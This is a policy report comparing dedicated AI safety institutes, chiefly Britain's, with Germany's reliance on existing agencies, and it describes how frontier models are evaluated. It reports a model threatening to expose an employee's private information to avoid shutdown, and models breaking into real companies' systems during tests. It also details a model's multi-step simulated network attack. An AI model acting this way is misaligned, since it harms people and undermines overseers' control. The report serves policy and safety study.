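# Dedicated AI safety institutes or AI safety within national digital strategies

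## The choice and how it arose

Governments have organised the study of risks from advanced artificial intelligence in several ways. Some have founded an AI safety institute, a public body with its own leadership, staff and budget whose main job is to test advanced AI systems and work out what harm they could do. Others have handled those risks as part of a national digital strategy and left them to the ministries, regulators and research centres that already dealt with technology. A few have pooled staff from existing agencies under a new name. Britain founded the first dedicated institute in November 2023. Germany relied on its existing agencies until 2026, when it opened a pooled body like the one France already had.

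A digital strategy is a government's plan for digital technology as a whole, usually covering growth, adoption, infrastructure, skills and public services. A recent German example is the final report of the federal government's AI taskforce. According to dpa-AFX's *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'* (2026), the taskforce wants at least 80 per cent of large companies and 55 per cent of small and medium-sized ones to use AI by 2030. It also wants three times as many AI startups, and 90 per cent of federal authorities using at least one AI application in their core work. The statement of the overall goal lists security among the things innovation should bring, between prosperity and social progress.

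### What a government needs

The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Matt Clifford, who had represented the British Prime Minister at the first international summit on AI safety, told MPs a week later why such models are hard to govern. More investment brings more capability, he said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He put the rumoured training cost of GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, at about $60 million, and expected the models of 2024 to have had between 10 and 100 times that investment. But he said that neither governments nor developers can tell before a model exists what it will be able to do, particularly in specific domains. Someone therefore has to test each model to find out.

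Such a test, called an evaluation, is a structured check of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator might ask whether the model can help a user plan a biological attack from start to finish, or carry out a large cyber-attack. Doing this well takes many careful steps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises guidance that begins with setting the objective and choosing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Evaluators then decide how the model will generate its answers and how to score them, so that results are comparable. They also work on "capability elicitation", adjusting the test until the model performs as well as it can, because a low score may reflect a poor test rather than a weak model. They then go through the logs and debug the test.

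A government therefore needs people who can do this work, including some who know things that companies do not. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, largely with its own staff, which Clifford considered responsible. But he argued that private companies lack the knowledge of the most extreme cyber and biological threats that a proper test requires. He also doubted that the next model would be tested for as long, because OpenAI now had rivals and testing delays sales. When Germany decided on its own institute in June 2026, its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also spoke first of the people it needed, saying it should bring together "top expertise", according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

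Testers need access to models, preferably pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before its developer makes it available to customers. Britain's institute has become known for pre-release testing, most recently of Anthropic's Mythos series and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Clifford's minimum was that governments should get a model in whatever form the public will get it. If the developer plans to offer a chatbot, testing through a chatbot is enough. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), the testers must be able to fine-tune it too, and if the developer intends to release the whole model for anyone to download and alter, the testers need the whole model. Britain had also agreed with companies on what he called logging-free access, under which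 the testers' inputs would not go into any future version of the model. This matters when the inputs draw on a security service's knowledge of weapons.

Finally, someone has to turn the results into advice that a minister can use, because even a scientifically excellent evaluation may not help with a decision. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published guidance for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access. According to UK AISI's summary, they should first establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step.

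### Safety and security

The terms "safety" and "security" cause trouble because governments distinguish them differently, and German has a single word, *Sicherheit*, for both. The new German body, AISI Deutschland, splits the work between two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles security, which means protecting an AI system and its data against attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) handles safety, which covers unintended errors. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives the examples of a self-driving car that recognises an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour on an X-ray.

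In 2023, Clifford used "safety" far more broadly, to cover what powerful systems can do, who gets to use them, and whether they act as their users intended. When the committee's chair pressed him, he agreed that unacceptable bias was a safety risk, and he added electoral interference and misinformation. A terrorist getting help from a chatbot is a safety problem in this usage, whereas the German division would put it under security, if anywhere.

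Some events involve both kinds of *Sicherheit*, safety and security. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted that their models broke into real companies' computer systems during tests, without anyone having planned it. Such a break-in is both an unintended error and a cyber-attack. dpa-AFX mentions these cases straight after conceding that the line between safety and security is not always clear. The institutes' names do little to clarify the distinction. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the "S" in the German name stands for both words.

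### From Bletchley to an international network

The summit that Clifford described took place at Bletchley Park in England at the start of November 2023. Clifford was an organiser and writes with pride, but he is specific about what the governments agreed. All 28 countries present, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on what frontier AI is, what risks it carries and how they might work together on them. They also commissioned a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and agreed to meet again.

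The agreement most relevant to national institutes came from a smaller meeting on the second day, for what Clifford called "like-minded" countries. Nine leading developers agreed with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia to work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. China did not take part. Clifford denied any quarrel and said the reason was jurisdiction, since Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's customers. Every government that had joined the agreement now needed somebody to do the testing.

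Britain used the summit to launch its institute, which the UK government calls the world's first. The Atlantic Council recounts that by the following spring the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the European Union had set up an AI Office with a safety unit. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the short *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The countries and the EU said they intended to coordinate their work and make their technical methods compatible, and they declared an ambition to build an international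 network. Possible steps included sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and designing evaluations together.

These undertakings are soft, and nothing in the text obliges anyone to found an institute. The signatories "commend" the creation of institutes, the list of steps opens with "may include", and information about models is to be shared only "as appropriate". The leaders' declaration to which the text was annexed gives governments even more room. Its fourth paragraph, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supports efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", so a government that meant to leave the work entirely to its regulators could sign it in good faith.

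Germany signed the Seoul commitment but did not found an institute for another two years. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the National Security Council's decision of 8 June 2026 as implementing that commitment. The decision is consistent with the commitment's general direction, but Germany could have complied with the text without an institute, so its change of course in 2026 needs an explanation other than an obligation to comply.

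The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. These were the Seoul signatories without Germany and Italy, plus Kenya. The network's mission statement called the members "technical organisations", and they included "government mandated offices" as well as institutes (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

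In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain is its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. The network's publications since then fit the new name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, and the guidance for outside evaluators followed when the members met in Seoul in 2026. After that meeting, UK AISI listed the same ten members that the network had at its launch. Germany is still not a member, although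 Pralle and colleagues read its joint statements with Britain and France as a sign that it means to join.

The network also does not include every institute. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, includes India among the countries that have set one up and stresses how much the institutes differ in structure.

### Four separate decisions

Much of the argument over whether a country "needs an institute" runs together four decisions that a government can take one at a time.

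A government can write a growth plan for AI and run a safety institute in the same year, as Britain has done. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* describes how the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology housed the institute while carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme of computing capacity and "AI Growth Zones". When Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department in July 2026, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, took over the institute, AI strategy and AI adoption across the public sector, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Two months later, Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce that drives AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Germany has also combined the two. Its National Security Council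 decided on a safety institute in June and set up an AI taskforce with adoption targets the same summer.

Governments must also decide which department hosts the work. Britain changed the host department in 2026, but the official fact sheet does not give the institute a new legal form or a power to regulate. In Germany, *AI Security Institute* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, recommends making the digital ministry the single clear lead, with the Chancellery and the interior and defence ministries involved. It treats the institute's legal basis separately.

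An AI safety institute's legal form affects whom it can hire. German law generally stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, and Bitkom wants a statute that makes an exception. An institute can be a unit inside a ministry, a separate authority, or a state-owned company, which Pralle and colleagues favour for Germany. It can also have no separate legal existence. France's INESIA brings together four existing organisations, and AISI Deutschland has started as what the German government calls a virtual institution, with its permanent form still undecided.

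The remaining decision is whether the body can regulate companies by giving them orders, fining them or forbidding a release. The European AI Office both evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the law on them. AISI Deutschland, by contrast, is to have no regulatory powers, even though both agencies that supply its core have enforcement powers.

### The positions and where they part

Three positions have emerged. Supporters of a dedicated institute hold that judging frontier models is specialist work, which a government will do well only through a body set up for that purpose with its own staff, money and leadership. Supporters of integration hold that AI risks arise in fields that existing authorities already understand and have the power to regulate, so new money and expertise should go to them. Supporters of a pooled body hold that a government can quickly create a single point of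 contact for AI safety by bringing together the experts it already employs.

In practice people combine the two approaches. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, one of the researchers who drew up an early concept for a German institute, asked for an umbrella structure with links to the BSI, the BNetzA, industry and science, and said the researchers did not want "another centre". According to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), a motion by the German Greens would turn AISI Deutschland into an independent testing body and also expand the BSI. Parliament first debated the motion on 13 November 2026, and it has gone to committee.

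The disagreement comes down to five practical questions:

- Which arrangement can recruit and pay people who could otherwise work for the developers?
- Which will developers trust with models they have not yet released?
- Which keeps safety a political priority when the same government is chasing growth?
- How broad should the remit be, and how much of it would duplicate what other agencies do?
- When testers find something dangerous, who can make a company act on it?

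## The case for a dedicated institute, as in Britain

Few researchers can test a frontier model well, and the companies that build such models compete for them. Supporters of a dedicated institute therefore argue that a government should gather the researchers it can get in a single body, free them from other duties and let them work fast. German supporters make this argument in detail because they were still trying to persuade their government until June 2026.

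### The argument and its backers

In *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper of June 2026, Bitkom complains that the German government lacks a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models can do. It wants an institute that works like a technology start-up inside the government, and explicitly not like a conventional authority or research centre. Its plan puts recruitment ahead of almost everything else. Germany should first find a technical head with a top international reputation, who can then recruit a founding team good enough to attract everyone else. The team should also publish at the leading AI conferences, as the British one does, because research excellence brings credibility. Bitkom thinks this is why developers voluntarily give UK AISI access to unreleased models, since they benefit from the testers' expertise. If that is right, spreading the same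 specialists over several agencies could leave no group skilled enough to be useful to developers.

Developers decide when a model comes out, so a tester who needs months to hire someone or get computing time will miss the release. Bitkom therefore wants an institute that can hire and get computing time quickly. It also wants other parts of government to handle topics such as competitiveness and data centres, so that the testers aren't distracted or drawn into politics.

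Fox and Leicht (2025) argue in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that an institute that advises but does not regulate will find it easier to gain companies' trust and build the working relationship that security testing requires. Both work for KIRA, a think tank on AI risks. Their text appeared as a newspaper article on 17 March 2025, and KIRA sent its submission to the Chancellery and three ministries the same day, according to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register. The article and the submission are the same text, so they count as one contribution to the debate.

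Pralle and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, explain why a developer might fear voluntarily showing AISI Deutschland a weakness in its model. The BNetzA can ask the European Commission to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and it could later rely on the developer's disclosure in such a request. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer. This would protect the institute's relationship with developers, but it would also keep specific warnings from reaching the agencies with legal powers.

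A government without its own testers has to rely on what others tell it. When Britain founded its institute, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, also warned in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that private firms could face legal consequences for running tests for national security risks, which draw on very sensitive knowledge.

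Allies are a better source than companies, but they have interests too. Fox and Leicht write that it may be a "pious hope" to expect Washington or London to share critical findings with Germany in time, especially findings that touch their own national interests. They add that an ally will share only if it knows somebody in Berlin who can judge the information and act on it. In their view, the European AI Office cannot fill the gap because it has no mandate for national security. Bitkom's paper illustrates Germany's dependence on allies. It cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos to show that Germany needs its own picture of frontier models, but its evidence is a post on UK AISI's website. The example also weakens the case a little, because Germany got the post without giving anything in return.

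Some of the argument's backers have a stake in it. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including, by its own account, nearly all the global players. OpenAI also lobbies for a German institute and offers its experience from abroad, according to the Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). A company that expects a government to test its models has an obvious reason to prefer a tester that cannot fine it. That preference is some evidence for the argument about trust, which is a claim about what developers will do voluntarily. But it is not evidence that voluntary testing protects the public well enough, a question on which the industry is not neutral.

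### From taskforce to institute

Britain's institute began as a taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Donelan announced in April 2023. When Ian Hogarth arrived as its chair in June, the technology ministry had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that it had assembled 50 years of collective experience at the frontier within 11 weeks. By the end of October it claimed 150. Years of experience are a crude measure because they don't show what anyone achieved, but the government had gone from one specialist to a research team since June.

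In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce named hiring as its hardest challenge: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Its recruits that autumn included Jade Leung from OpenAI, who became the institute's chief technology officer in 2024. The Taskforce also worked with 11 outside organisations, including the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so its researchers had a link to secret knowledge that companies lack.

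Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the Taskforce's work would continue in an AI Safety Institute, which opened on 2 November with the Taskforce's research team as its core. The Taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Those tasks stayed with the ministry as policy work, while the institute took on evaluation and safety research. Britain had no dedicated institute in the strict sense until this separation.

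The founding paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on safety, and exchanging information with other governments, companies and researchers. It also stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute was part of the technology ministry until it moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026.

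The staff grew quickly. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the number above 30 before the Seoul summit that May. Bitkom puts total staff, not just researchers, at more than 250 for 2026.

In early 2024 the institute worked in four areas (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Some researchers studied the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Others studied autonomous systems, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and others tried to break the safeguards that developers build into their models. Work on societal impacts, led by the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, included an experiment on career advice in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers and varied the parents' wealth. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent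 parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13 per cent of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian.

### How a test runs

Before an institute can test a company's unreleased model, the two have to agree on the terms of access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised Britain pre-release access before the Bletchley summit, but those promises did not settle who could see what. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the access agreements, which Britain was then negotiating with three companies, were "hugely complex" because they had to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and national security at once. Britain did not ask for the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the public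 would not receive them either.

The institute cannot test every model, so it estimates which ones are most likely to be dangerous. In 2024 it based this estimate mainly on how much computing power a developer had used for training and how widely the model would be available. To design a test, the testers then need a risk model, an account of how a capability could lead to real harm and who could cause it. For example, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, testers simulating an inexperienced attacker should ask the kind of questions such a person would ask, and might take them from recorded conversations with inexperienced people.

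The institute uses several methods, which differ greatly in cost:

- In automated tests, a model answers large sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme by experts. Human experts' scores serve to calibrate the grader.
- In agent tests, the model gets software tools and has to complete a task of many steps on its own.
- In red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and probe what it can do and whether its safeguards hold.
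- In human uplift studies, people attempt a task with the model's help, and researchers compare their results with those of people using existing tools such as internet search.

Because testers often have little time before a release, UK AISI has piloted a three-tier system. The light round consists of automated tests and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and the report. If it finds something worrying, the team spends another one to two weeks on a standard round, in which people adapt the tests to the model by hand and experts begin to probe it. The most thorough round adds full red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, and can last several weeks. This system saves effort, but it relies on the light round to detect signs of a problem. UK AISI acknowledges that the light round could miss them, and says that how well one tier predicts the next is an open scientific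 question.

A raw score means little by itself, so the testers compare it with the scores of human experts, novices or other leading models. They use different tasks for capability elicitation (finding ways to get the model's best performance) and for the final test, because reusing tasks would overstate what the model can do. They run the tests with Inspect, a software framework that the institute wrote and made publicly available.

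After testing, the developer receives feedback and can strengthen its safeguards before release. The institute does not certify models as safe. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only some of its results. When UK AISI released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it explained that in its first years it had shared results mainly within government and with the companies. Outsiders therefore have to judge much of the institute's work by its reputation, though they can examine some cases themselves, including the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview.

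### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it considered the model so dangerous that it was launching an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts. A government trying to decide who was right needed a test by someone independent of Anthropic.

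UK AISI had tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely complete tasks for beginners. The institute first gave Mythos "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

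Each of these challenges tests a single skill, while a real attack links many steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

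By a standard statistical calculation, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the result shows that the model could finish the attack, but not how reliably. The average number of steps completed is a better guide to progress because it includes the failed attempts. Even that average may understate the model's ability, because UK AISI limited the model to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

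The institute explained the test's limits. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulated company had no defenders watching and lacked protective software that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview, once given access, could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

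This gave the British government a more precise answer than either side of the public argument. Anthropic was right that the model was a step up from earlier ones, but the evidence did not cover the well-protected systems that would worry a security service most. It pointed to organisations that neglect basic security as the ones exposed, so UK AISI recommended installing security updates, controlling who has access, configuring systems securely and keeping logs. It also referred organisations to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity authority. UK AISI's post does not give the date Anthropic granted access or any private advice to ministers, so it is unclear from the post how much warning the government had before the announcement. CERTAIN reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to take part in the release.

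The findings were out of date within weeks. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that UK AISI was already building harder simulations with active defences. A single study commissioned in April would have been outdated by mid-May, which is a good argument for a permanent team with its own test networks.

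### Early timing and a prime minister's backing

The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that Britain's success may have little to do with how it organised the work. Britain started early, and its prime minister cared about the work. Sunak himself announced that the leading companies would open their models. Hogarth reported jointly to him and to the technology secretary, and the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office. Bitkom, which wants Germany to copy the British model, writes that the prime minister personally helped to recruit the first top researchers. A country that starts three years later, under a head of government with other interests, could copy the organisation and get much less from it.

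The chronology supports this objection. Companies promised Britain early access in June 2023, the same month Hogarth found only one frontier researcher in the ministry. Research excellence therefore cannot have won those first promises, even if Bitkom is right about later ones. The Taskforce also had no special legal form. It was part of the ministry, subject to the usual Treasury controls and rules on appointments and conflicts of interest.

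Supporters can reply that a prime minister's backing explains how the work started but not why it continued. The companies' promises were not binding, and Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could walk away the next day. Sunak left office in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a junior technology minister's written answer to Parliament, states that the institute had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers, both before and after release. The Mythos evaluation came six months later, under a government of a different party from Sunak's. By then the institute had its own test networks and years of results for comparison, so working with it could be useful to a developer.

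The reply is persuasive about continuity, but one country's history cannot show how much of the cooperation came from the institute's skill and how much from habit or a wish to avoid legislation. It also supports a narrower conclusion than some supporters draw. Britain needed a permanent team with a single task and a leader researchers wanted to work for, and it built one inside an ordinary ministry. Germany cannot start as early as Britain did, and Pralle and colleagues warn that pre-release access may be hard to get whatever form its institute takes.

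## The case for using existing agencies, as in Germany until 2026

If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, Germany already has an authority that supervises the bank. Supporters of using existing agencies use cases like this to argue that it is easier to teach a financial supervisor about AI than to teach AI specialists about banking, and they would say the same of medical devices, machinery and power grids. German governments relied on existing agencies until June 2026, although it is not always clear whether they chose this approach or had not decided on an alternative.

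### Supervising AI where people use it

The BSI made the technical case in May 2023, for a Bundestag hearing on generative AI. It argued that legal requirements should depend on the application (BSI, 2023). A language model that invents facts is a nuisance in marketing but can do serious damage in a critical area, so the BSI wanted a separate risk analysis for each critical use. It saw no point in treating generative AI differently from other AI, and proposed general security standards for every AI application on the EU market, with further standards for particular industries.

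The BSI also opposed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wrote that nobody could effectively check whether developers were obeying such a ban. It preferred to keep powerful systems out of critical areas until they had passed effective tests. This is more practical for a country like Germany, which can inspect its own hospitals and grid operators but has little power over an AI laboratory in California.

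The federal government made a similar argument in *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, a written answer to Parliament from January 2024. It described the EU's AI Act as product regulation and said that regulation should apply where risks actually arise.

Existing authorities also have legal powers, which Britain's institute lacks. The German law that implements the AI Act relies on these authorities. According to KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), an AI company association's summary of the government's draft, the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) becomes the central supervisor, but authorities that already supervise a sector continue to do so. The financial supervisor BaFin, for example, remains responsible for AI in finance. In education and social affairs, 16 state authorities stay in charge.

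In a presentation on AI supervision, the Bundesnetzagentur listed the aims of such an arrangement as avoiding duplicate structures, assigning supervisory tasks to few authorities, and keeping procedures lean for companies. A maker of medical devices already deals with authorities that check whether its products are safe, and it would rather not explain the same product to another one. But the presentation also had an entry for areas without any market surveillance. Integration works less well there because no experienced authority exists and someone has to build one.

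An institute that tests finished models can report a problem only after the developer has made most of its choices. A government that writes safety into its digital policy can act earlier by attaching conditions to research grants, helping to draft technical standards, and deciding what its own authorities may buy. Germany did some of this through its MISSION KI initiative, which has been developing a voluntary quality standard for AI, with test procedures, mainly for low-risk systems, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Such work can cover ordinary applications that an institute testing frontier models would not examine.

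Even supporters of an institute accept much of this argument. Bitkom does not want a German institute to work on labour law, consumer protection, data protection or AI ethics, because other bodies already deal with them.

The argument is weaker for misuse. A criminal can use a model to write malware without a sector authority's approval, and no hospital or bank is involved until the attack. The BSI's 2023 statement listed malware, deceptive messages and disinformation among the dangers of generative AI, and none of them depends on a regulated company using the model in a risky way. To prepare for such attacks, a government needs to know what the model can do for anyone who gets hold of it.

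Supporters of integration can answer that the European Union's AI Office already employs people to deal with the models themselves. It supervises general-purpose models for all member states, so a middle-sized country could reasonably decide that a second team in its own capital would be a poor use of scarce specialists. This is probably the best argument for integration in Germany's case, but Britain could not use it because it is outside the EU.

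However, the AI Office's job does not cover everything a national government worries about. Pralle and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the whole EU market rather than by one member state's exposure, while national security remains each country's responsibility. A model that made it easier to attack a particular German network might therefore matter a great deal to the German government without being a priority for the AI Office.

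### A strategy for growth, research and trust

Germany published its national AI strategy in 2018, earlier than most countries, and updated it in December 2020 with more weight on the pandemic, sustainability and the climate. According to the OECD, the government wanted to make Germany and Europe leading places for developing and using AI, to ensure responsible development for the common good, and to embed AI in society ethically, legally and culturally. Safety appeared in the strategy mostly as a quality of good products and rules. This was natural in 2018, because chatbots could not yet help anyone attack a company network.

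The government first set aside €3 billion for its AI strategy up to 2025 and added €2 billion in June 2020. By June 2024 it had directed €3.38 billion to specific projects. It had aimed for 100 new AI professorships by 2025 and had created 150 by 2023. But the OECD found that the strategy had no detailed roadmap and few specific targets or indicators of progress.

The research, economic affairs and labour ministries led the strategy jointly, and each monitored its own measures. This arrangement could be awkward, as it was at the Bletchley summit. Germany sent the economics minister, Robert Habeck, and the minister for digital affairs and transport, Volker Wissing, whose ministry was not one of the three. The labour and research ministries did not take part because, the federal government told Parliament, the summit did not focus on research questions or the effects of AI on work. That was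 defensible for a two-day meeting, but it left the ministry that funded AI research out of the talks that led to the international work on safety science.

### The agencies and research centres

The BSI came closest to doing the work of a safety institute. Since 2021 it has had a site on the campus of Saarland University in Saarbrücken, with about 30 staff and two AI units (Kühn 2025, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, conference talk in Linz). One unit works on the security of AI, and the other develops assessment methods and supports consumer protection.

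Kühn's list of tasks is long for a group of that size. The BSI develops criteria, methods and tools for testing AI systems. It studies new attacks that target or use AI, and looks for defences against them. It also examines techniques for making AI explainable, helps others use AI to protect their computers, informs consumers, and sits on international committees. A team with so many duties can gain a broad view of the subject, but it will struggle to spend weeks on a single model before each release, as UK AISI does.

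Much of the BSI's output has been guidance published with foreign partners. The 2023 guidelines on developing secure AI systems, led by the British and American cybersecurity authorities, cover the risks at each stage of a system's life. Later texts cover programming assistants, the use of AI in industrial plants, and the supply chain. In its advice on systems built around language models, the BSI warned against trusting their output blindly and letting them run fully autonomously without human oversight. Engineers and managers can apply this advice immediately, but a minister cannot use it to determine whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

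The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has an Institute for AI Safety and Security, whose name suggests a counterpart to Britain's AI Safety Institute. The DLR set it up around the turn of 2021 and officially opened it in November 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit. The DLR (2022) planned up to 75 staff in Ulm for work on safety and another 45 in Sankt Augustin for work on security. Germany later divided the two fields, both called *Sicherheit* in German, between two agencies.

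The institute mostly studies the use of AI in transport and industry. Its researchers in Ulm develop methods for testing the software that automated cars use to perceive their surroundings. In Sankt Augustin, they look for ways to let companies use sensitive data without losing control of it. At the opening, researchers showed a car whose data stayed in the vehicle while an outside service ran calculations on it, and a robot that steered around obstacles. The institute also coordinates a group of projects, with more than 80 partners, on data exchange in transport.

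It is hard to determine how to authorise an AI system that continues to learn after it enters service. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* lists this problem among the institute's research questions, along with how to design AI that meets technical standards throughout its life. The DLR brings decades of experience in certifying aircraft and other safety-critical systems to this work.

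That experience also explains why the institute did not test frontier models. An engineer certifies a braking system by testing it against a written description of what it is for and what it must never do. Someone testing a frontier model has no such description, because the task is to find out what the model can do, including things its developer never intended. The DLR's published research programme does not include such open-ended testing. The institute was a good example of integration in its own field, and the AI strategy expressly provided for its research, but it did not fill the gap that Britain's institute was created to fill.

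Germany also relied on publicly funded research centres. The federal government pays five university centres for AI a total of €50 million a year, and some of their researchers work on safety. It also spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects for safe and ethically responsible AI, according to the Bundesregierung (2025), a fall of roughly a sixth in the year after the first safety summit. German funding is not directly comparable with the £66 million a year that Pralle and colleagues give for UK AISI, because the institute works mostly on safety while the German centres also do much other research. But university researchers choose their own questions, and a government cannot count on them to interrupt their work when a developer offers a model for two weeks.

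### What the government told Parliament

In the winter after the Bletchley summit, Bundestag members from the AfD, an opposition party, asked whether the government planned a counterpart to the British and American institutes and, if not, which existing body could do the job. The government replied in January 2024 that it was following developments in both countries and that, with the AI Act, it was pursuing its "own approach" to regulating and supervising AI within the European Union. It did not name an existing body.

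The AI Act was a reason, but an incomplete one. It sets out what companies must do and who enforces the rules, whereas the British institute's job was to find out what models could do, and a country can have both. The government answered a question about expertise by citing a law, which left open where the expertise would come from.

The AfD asked about the subject again in 2025, under a new government, citing press reports of a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its shutdown. The government's answer, printed paper 21/968 of 22 July 2025, is the most detailed official account of the German arrangement in its last year.

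In it, the government gave the AI Office the main role. The AI Office directly supervises general-purpose models and can take measures to make providers comply with the AI Act. It also watches for unforeseen risks from these models and reports on them to the member states. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must notify the authorities but do not need a licence, and the EU's code of practice for such models provides for outside evaluations. Given this EU law, the government planned no national rules for AI models.

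On cybersecurity it looked to the BSI, the agency on which Germany relied most and which it wanted to strengthen. It acknowledged that the BSI still needed new powers to monitor the security of AI systems effectively, and the government was examining a change to the law.

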